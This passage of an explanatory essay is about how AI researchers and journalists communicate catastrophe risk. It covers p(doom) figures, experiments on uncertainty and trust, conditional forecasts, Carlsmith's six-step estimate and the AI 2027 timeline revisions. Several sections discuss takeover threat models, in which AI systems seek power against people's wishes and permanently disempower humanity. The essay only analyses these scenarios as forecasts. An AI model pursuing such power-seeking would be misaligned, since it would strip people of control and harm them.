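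The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, takes a similar approach because it has to represent about a hundred experts who disagree. According to Axios, the 2026 edition says that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control of AI. The report also says that AI is improving at some of the abilities this would require, such as working without supervision, and that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

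The report's claim about current systems is the easiest to defend, since researchers can test what those systems can do, but it goes out of date quickly. The report appeared in February 2026, and Axios repeated the claim about "today's systems" in September, after companies had released several new models. The claim may still have been true, since hacking a company is very different from taking control of humanity, but a journalist who repeats it should give its date. Readers can't tell from the report's claim about the future whether the more worried experts have a 5% or a 50% chance in mind. An IPCC-style rating would at least give them a likelihood, but the authors would first have to agree on one.

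Some arguments for precaution don't need an estimate of the risk. In the stronger version of the airplane argument, for example, a speaker demands good evidence that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone launches it. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a Canadian study in which people read about disagreement over an invented micro-organism in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the micro-organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

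Nobody can show that delay is safe either, which weakens this argument. It also needs a way to exclude far-fetched dangers, or it would forbid almost anything new.

A speaker can avoid these problems by asking how large the risk must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose an inspection program would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and the same money could save 10,000 lives in some other way. With 8.3 billion people alive, the program is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 83,000. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both support it. But both have to believe that inspections would cut the risk by a tenth, and that figure is also a guess.

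### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only a number, for example that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

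The researchers then combined the results of their four online experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| Effect of admitting uncertainty | With a numerical range | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

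People trusted a number less when they knew it was uncertain, which is reasonable. Giving a range barely reduced their trust in the people behind the number, and describing the uncertainty in words reduced it only a little. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate of 3.9% had no clear effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see a number as more uncertain, so an AI researcher who says "an estimated 10%" probably won't convey her doubts.

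The range may have done less harm because its limits showed people how far off the number might be, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" left them to guess. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues tested the importance of limits more directly in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). They told 1,174 American adults that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Some also read that it could rise as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 feet. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in this group than among people who saw only the 4-foot estimate.

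Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". With this addition, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who saw only the 4-foot estimate. Gustafson and Rice classify this difference as not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the storm-surge sentence cancelled the benefit of the range. It isn't clear that the sentence made scientists less trusted than if they had admitted no uncertainty.

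Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants and distinguished four types of uncertainty: ranges and probabilities, known gaps in knowledge, disagreement among experts or evidence, and the possibility that scientific findings will change. Communicating disagreement never had a positive overall effect and accounted for most of the negative effects. Known gaps had mixed effects, and few researchers had studied the fourth type. Gustafson and Rice report that ranges and probabilities had no negative effects, but their table includes a 1995 study in which these increased trust while making the source seem less expert.

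The pattern is weaker than this summary may suggest. Many of the experiments were small, and the effect can depend on the subject. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested all four types on 2,247 Americans. Only disagreement did any harm, and only for climate change, not for food labels or dangerous machinery. Other researchers later pooled 71 experiments and found only tiny effects on credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised it by 0.09 standard deviations and disagreement lowered it by 0.08, though the second effect could be due to chance.

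Newer research is similarly mixed. Gretton and Mastroianni, who work for the Canadian government, conclude that health officials can often admit uncertainty without losing trust, but also describe exceptions. In one German study, people trusted a scientist less after he called his own estimate of long COVID "of limited significance". *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about glasses as protection against COVID-19. Giving a margin of error along with a plain-language description of the evidence reduced trust in the information in Norway, but the drop in the United States was much smaller and could be due to chance. Admitting uncertainty also made people less likely to say they would wear the glasses.

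Such results are hard to compare because researchers measure uncertainty in many ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures in 58 studies.

### From unemployment figures to extinction

In its *Paper Summary*, AI Impacts concluded from the work of van der Bles and colleagues that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is fair for official statistics, but the experiments were about facts such as how many people were out of work. Statisticians had measured those facts and could calculate how large the error might be.

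A range for p(doom) also differs from a range for sea level because no outcome would show which probability in "1% to 30%" was right, whereas someone can check in a hundred years how far the sea has risen. People may trust ranges for sea level because they assume that scientists calculated the limits. If an AI researcher admits that she guessed the limits of her range, people may trust it less, and "it's only a guess" could hurt her as "of limited significance" hurt the German scientist.

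The speakers differ too. British readers had little reason to think that the civil servants who count the unemployed would profit from a high number, whereas many people already suspected that Hubinger's warning was marketing. Giving a range is unlikely to remove that suspicion. But van der Bles and colleagues found that people with positive and negative views of immigration reacted the same way to uncertainty about migration figures, so a divisive subject doesn't necessarily change the effect.

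Admitting uncertainty may help more in the long run. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues in which people lost trust in a government representative when a COVID-19 vaccine turned out to be less effective than expected. They lost less trust if the first message had admitted uncertainty. Similarly, an AI researcher who admits uncertainty in her forecasts about next year's models could lose less trust if one turns out wrong.

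The results about disagreement are probably the most relevant to AI, since experts' p(doom) figures conflict openly. Researchers can't honestly hide this disagreement, but they can begin with what they agree on, such as the fact that current systems can't take control of humanity, before explaining where they differ. In an experiment on environmental policy that Gustafson and Rice describe, however, greater agreement among experts increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion.

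## Probabilities that depend on what people do

A researcher can honestly give a reporter several different values for her p(doom) without changing her beliefs about AI. The danger depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence and what precautions they take, so the number changes with the decisions she assumes.

### One set of beliefs, five headlines

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century. If they do, she thinks there is a 60% chance that governments and companies will have adopted strong new safeguards by then. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% with those safeguards and 20% without them. If nobody builds superintelligence, she expects no AI catastrophe.

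The chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence is then 11% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%). Her overall probability is half that, or 5.5%, because there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it.

| What the figure assumes | Probability | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence without new safeguards | 20% | "One-in-five chance of AI catastrophe, researcher warns" |
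| Someone builds superintelligence | 11% | "Superintelligence would carry 11% risk of disaster" |
| Nothing | 5.5% | "AI researcher puts p(doom) at 5.5%" |
| Someone builds superintelligence with new safeguards | 5% | "Safeguards would cut AI risk by three-quarters" |
| Nothing (chance of no catastrophe) | 94.5% | "AI catastrophe unlikely, says researcher" |

Anyone who saw only the first and last headlines would think that two researchers disagreed.

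The overall probability would be 2.5% if safeguards were certain and 10% if they were impossible. Someone who hears "5.5% overall" and "5% with safeguards" might conclude that safeguards hardly matter, without realizing that the 5.5% already includes a good chance of safeguards and an even chance that nobody builds superintelligence.

Someone deciding whether to pay into a pension should use the 5.5%, while a government deciding whether to require safeguards needs the 20% and the 5%. But the difference between those two figures isn't necessarily how much safeguards would reduce the risk. Governments that adopt safeguards may also be more careful in other ways, which would make safeguards look more effective than they are. Or governments may act only after a frightening accident. Safeguards would then be most common where AI had already proved dangerous, and would look less effective than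 they are. The researcher can avoid both problems by estimating how much the risk would fall if governments introduced safeguards and nothing else changed.

### Fatalism

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023), a physicist who takes the risk seriously, calls the idea of a "probability of doom" badly misleading because people can make choices that make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The term began to frustrate him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions couldn't change the result. He thinks it is mainly useful as marketing, since a high or low number from a respected person makes others ask why.

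Nielsen's objection doesn't make p(doom) meaningless, because a probability can take human choices into account, as the researcher's 5.5% does. The objection applies best to the people who make those choices. Amodei helps decide what Anthropic does as its chief executive, so when he gives a 25% chance of things going very badly, he is partly forecasting his own conduct. He could reply that rivals would build the same systems without him. To make that argument with numbers, he would have to give two probabilities of things going very badly, one if Anthropic carries on as planned and one if it stops.

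Nielsen's evidence for fatalism is what he has heard people say, and he cites no study of how the public reacts. Jain found that most voters who think extinction is likely don't treat AI as a top political issue. This would fit Nielsen's theory, but it has other explanations.

A warning can avoid fatalism by identifying the choices that affect the outcome. The Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) answers "No". In it, the computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. He and his colleagues considered an AI-assisted terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They concluded that the outcome depends largely on the choices companies and governments are making now.

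Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly protected model whose developer controls access to it. These developers can filter requests and monitor users, and he thinks they can make a model very secure against most misuse if they use all the tools available. Listeners learn from this what to demand of a company, which they couldn't learn from a percentage. But the attack he describes is far smaller than extinction, and nobody has comparable tools for controlling a superintelligence.

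### Low forecasts that already assume action

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a low forecast as proof that nobody needs to do anything. Suppose a minister considers any risk below 6% acceptable, reads the researcher's 5.5% forecast, and cancels the planned safeguards. The researcher had assumed that the minister would probably keep them. Without them, the risk rises to 10% if no other government steps in.

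Forecasters can prevent this by giving one figure with action and one without, as the MIT Delphi study did. Its experts put the chance of catastrophe without new safeguards above 10% for 18 of the 24 types of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, only five stayed above 10% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

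*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median forecast was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A journalist who quotes the 1.5% should check whether models have already reached those levels. If they have, the 1.5% now applies, unless something else has also changed.

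### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke his own estimate into six steps. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that plan with an understanding of what power would let them do. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and all six must happen by 2070. In 2023 a group of superforecasters went through the same steps.

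| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power against people's wishes | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
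| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05). The superforecasters' figures multiply to only 0.2%, probably because each figure combines many people's answers, and the product of combined answers doesn't have to equal the combined total.

The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's even though they gave higher probabilities to the first three steps. They thought powerful AI was more likely and safe AI harder to build, but they were much more confident that people would stop dangerous systems before those systems did enormous damage or took over. They were also less sure that losing power permanently would count as an existential catastrophe.

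A reader can dispute one step and keep the rest. For example, someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's estimates except the third, and puts that step at 80%, gets a total of about 10%.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate also assumes that people will act. He gave the fourth step a 35% chance of not happening partly because he expected "warning shots", cases in which weaker systems misbehave and people respond. If governments and companies ignored the warning shots because experts put the risk at only 5%, the estimate would be too low.

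In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his total had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't specify in it which steps he had changed his mind about. He had always warned people not to rely on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Long chains of probabilities can also produce estimates that are too low. Many people hesitate to put any step above 90%. If they never do, the total can't exceed 53% for six steps (0.9⁶) or 28% for twelve. Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a version with three steps, which also came to about 5%. He also pointed out that catastrophe could happen by a route that skips one of his steps.

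*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the steps describe how to avoid catastrophe, when people should be asking how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can greatly change the estimate. A reader who has no idea about any of three steps, and so gives each 50%, gets a 12.5% chance of catastrophe (0.5³) if all three must go wrong for a catastrophe, but 87.5% if all three must go right for survival. Nate Soares, who raised a similar objection, put the chance of catastrophe above 77%, partly because he expected people to respond badly even to clear warnings.

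Neither arrangement is always correct. A reader should ask whether each step is necessary and try the estimate both ways. If the results are as far apart as 12.5% and 87.5%, she doesn't yet have an estimate worth quoting.

### Y2K and the ozone layer

When people act on a warning and avert the disaster, the warning can look exaggerated afterwards. This is called the prevention paradox, and its best-known example is Y2K. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years fixing the software used by banks, power companies and governments. The US Commerce Department estimated that this work cost the United States alone about $100 billion.

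On January 1, 2000, planes kept flying and the lights stayed on. Some systems did fail. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. But the collapse that some people had predicted didn't happen, and many later remembered Y2K as a false alarm or even a hoax.

The skeptics reasonably argued that countries such as Italy, which had done much less to prepare, didn't have many more problems. Defenders of the repairs answered that these countries used fewer computers and benefited from software that manufacturers elsewhere had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, because the repairs could have prevented serious failures and still cost more than necessary.

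The evidence is much better for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2009 a NASA team simulated a world without the treaty, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

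Today many people count the treaty as a success, while others mention the ozone hole as one more scare that came to nothing. Nielsen recalls noticing in his twenties that many of the disasters he had feared as a child hadn't happened. People had largely solved some of the problems, such as ozone depletion, but he only partly understood why other worries had faded.

People can fix AI in the same way only if the technology changes slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls the expectation that they will fix it the best skeptical response and agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has usually worked. But he also cites Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. CFCs were also easier to control than AI because a few companies made them, substitutes were available,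 and scientists could measure the damage for years before it became a disaster.

If AI never causes a catastrophe, its history will probably look more like Y2K than ozone. In the worked example, suppose governments adopt the safeguards, someone builds superintelligence, and everyone survives. The researcher had given survival a 95% chance under those conditions, so the result is hardly evidence against her estimate. It also doesn't show that the chance without safeguards was 20%.

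This also gives people who were wrong an excuse, because they can claim that their warning prevented a catastrophe. A researcher is more convincing if she says in advance which safeguards would lower her estimate and by how much. If governments adopt none of them and no catastrophe occurs, she can't credit her warning.

### Conditional forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks leading AI models for conditional forecasts as well as overall ones. The condition is how capable the best AI will be, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. Each model first forecasts the highest score any AI will have in six months. It then estimates the risk of various disasters if the actual score turns out higher or lower than it forecast.

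On September 10, 2026, the median forecast for the top score in March 2027 was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the AI models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when conditioned on a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. That would raise AIRO's overall estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. In the institute's survey of human experts, the estimated risk by 2030 was more than 12 times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. But the experts compared two very different worlds, while the AI models' estimates were based on only a somewhat higher score half a year ahead.

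A government can't simply choose AIRO's published condition. The institute has also asked the models about policy scenarios but calls those forecasts preliminary.

When the institute tested AI models around 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a condition meant. Experts who discussed this in 2026 thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions but expected gradual improvement. They also said that telling a model to assume very fast AI progress doesn't work well, because the model raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. This tendency could partly explain the factor of 1.42.

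Some forecasters even dispute the models' success on ordinary questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to the claim that AI matches superforecasters, because that claim compares the latest models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but today's superforecasters might do better than those of 2024.

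Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, since nobody can score one unless its condition comes true. This could complicate regulation that relies on them. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI forecasters with access to companies' code and research notes estimate the chance of specific disasters, such as a biological one, if a company goes ahead with its plans. A high estimate would trigger regulation before anything went wrong. But if regulators stopped the company, no one would find out whether the forecast was right, and the company could say that the danger had never existed. Regulators would have to judge the forecasters mainly by cases in which companies went ahead.

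### Does conditional wording change how people react?

No published experiment seems to have compared a single p(doom) with a pair of conditional figures, such as "20% without new safeguards and 5% with them". The closest evidence comes from research on frightening messages about other subjects. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on such messages, mostly about health. The messages generally influenced people's attitudes and behavior, and had more effect when they also told people they could do something about the danger.

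In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had students read an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the hopeless ending increased doubt about global warming, while the ending with solutions didn't.

These results suggest conditional figures could make people more willing to act, but a voter can do much less about superintelligence than a smoker can about cigarettes. The lower figure might also reassure people who assume someone else will provide the safeguards. Researchers could test this by giving one group "5.5%", a second group "20% without new safeguards and 5% with them", and a third group both, then asking all three how worried they are and whether regulation would help.

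## Forecast dates and what happens when they pass

Everyone can see when a forecast year has passed, although no one would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction. Warnings about AI often include a year, usually taken from a timeline, which is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, but a headline has room for only one. If that year passes without incident, readers will remember the forecaster as wrong.

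### One forecast, several dates

In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander set out his timeline for AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If each date means the end of that year, his forecast looks like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Average chance per year |
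|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to the end of 2027 | 25% | 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | 2.3% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | – |

Alexander's view implies a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If it does, he won't have been wrong, because he thought that outcome more likely.

A headline writer could take several dates from the same forecast. The forecaster's median is 2034, meaning he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The mode, or most likely single year, is probably 2027, because he puts so much probability into the next eighteen months. He also gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2045. "AGI in 2027" and "AGI in 2034" would both be defensible summaries of his view, but only the interval shows how unsure he is.

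The most likely year (the mode) is often earlier than the median in AI timelines, because AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades. So a forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive by then.

The median also moves as time passes. Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by January 2028 and Alexander has learned nothing else about AI. The 75% of his probability that remains must be rescaled to 100%, which moves his median six years later, to around 2040, even though he made no mistake. In reality he would learn a lot in those eighteen months, and some of it could pull the date earlier. Forecasters with timelines like his should expect their medians to drift later in uneventful years and jump earlier after surprising progress.

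A catastrophe could come years after AGI arrives. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance of reaching that point within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten.

### The title of *AI 2027*

The date that has caused the most confusion is in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, published that April. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. In the more hopeful of two endings, people slow down. In the other, they keep racing, and AI could move against humanity as early as 2030, according to Alexander's launch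 post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI doesn't wipe anyone out in 2027 in either ending.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Alexander explained in the launch post that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years or close to it. Lifland's own median was 2031, so he and Kokotajlo both thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

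The scenario's web page didn't explain this prominently until November 2025, when the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were later. In January 2026 they published a fuller record, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
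|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median forecast moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and then later by four years. The press coverage was almost entirely about the second change.

### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his timeline was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as an admission that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus had a fair point that detailed scenarios almost never come true exactly as written.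 Lifland agrees that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be right, but thinks the detail is useful.

Marcus then claimed much more than Kokotajlo's post supported. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". But a median of around 2030 leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date, so Marcus was making the same mistake of false certainty that he had complained about, in the opposite direction.

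The newspapers followed in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. wrote that the expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027", which misstated both what he had predicted and how confident he was. In Hungarian, Qubit joked in the headline *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) that the end of the world would have to be postponed. Antena 3 told Romanians that AI would no longer destroy the world soon, under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

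Both articles gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Their readers would conclude that Kokotajlo's forecast had slipped by seven years, when his median for AGI had slipped by about two and a half. The AI Futures Project said journalists had made two mistakes. They had compared the old most likely year with a different kind of estimate, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. They had also assumed that the dates on the group's website were Kokotajlo's, but the site was using Lifland's more cautious inputs.

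AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't published its old medians very prominently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) did put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

Later coverage contained similar mistakes. In October 2026, the headline of Sözcü's Turkish article *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* included "It will begin in 2028", but the text gave Kokotajlo's forecast as about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. The article also describes the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, which proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. That year is a goal, but anyone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* might think the forecast had slipped by thirteen years.

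### "In 2027 After All"

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

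The forecasts were also moving earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The reasons for the change included new test results and how impressive one recent model was. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters' timelines had shortened slightly again.

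The biggest change came in November, after METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, based on a combined score from many tests. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

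Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All of them now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027, at which point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

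The full title of their post ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors. The text is more careful than the title. It uses the word "likely", gives a range of probabilities and makes the forecast conditional on nobody slowing down. The group spent January explaining that it had never been confident about 2027. If that year passes without an intelligence explosion, critics will quote the November title against the group.

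News headlines again focused on the change of mind. The Chinese article's headline said a former OpenAI researcher had changed his tune, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year".

Other people who follow AI closely are less convinced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He also thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported that their work was speeding up. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the evidence. Tests favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and he points to data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, a gap he says is growing.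 He can't rule out METR's result, because he had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

In December 2026, the year in the forecast's title has not yet begun. Anyone who followed the headlines has read that the forecast failed and then that it was right, but nobody can know yet whether either is true.

### Hinton's "maybe a year"

In September 2026, Hinton privately briefed members of Congress. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also said many researchers now expected superintelligence in "only a few years".

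Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* merged Hinton's answer about superintelligence with his answer about how long Congress had to act, so Turkish readers would think he expected superintelligence within about a year. The headline of Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* kept "maybe a year" but left out that this was how long Congress had to act.

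A deadline for action is even harder to check than a date for AGI. If Congress does nothing by September 2027, there may be no visible sign that it has missed its chance. Many people will then assume that Hinton was wrong, though by his own account superintelligence could still be years away. He could reduce this risk by saying what he expects to become harder after a year. For example, companies might by then be using AI systems to build their successors, with too few people checking the work.

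Climate scientists have had the same problem. In 2018 the IPCC reported that to keep global warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. The media widely reported this as a 12-year deadline, according to the University of Central Florida. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, an American congresswoman, said in 2019 that young people felt the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally.

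Some of the critics were climate researchers. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally terrible would happen in 2030. He wrote that harm was already occurring and that every half a degree mattered, but that the report had not identified a cliff edge. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in 2019 that such deadlines are dangerous and that the IPCC should challenge this one publicly. One advantage of the 2030 target over "maybe a year" is that anyone can look up how it was calculated.

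### Forecasts that were too slow

Over the past year and a half, a speaker who chose a later date to avoid crying wolf would usually have been less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

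| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

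Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

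He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario, which critics had dismissed a year earlier. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so another writer might have picked a less favorable set. Test scores and revenue are also weak evidence of when AI could take control from people. Still, the errors are so large that a late date isn't the safe choice. If AGI arrives in 2029, an expert who assured people that it was decades away will lose credibility too, and governments that believed her will have had less time to prepare.

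### False alarms

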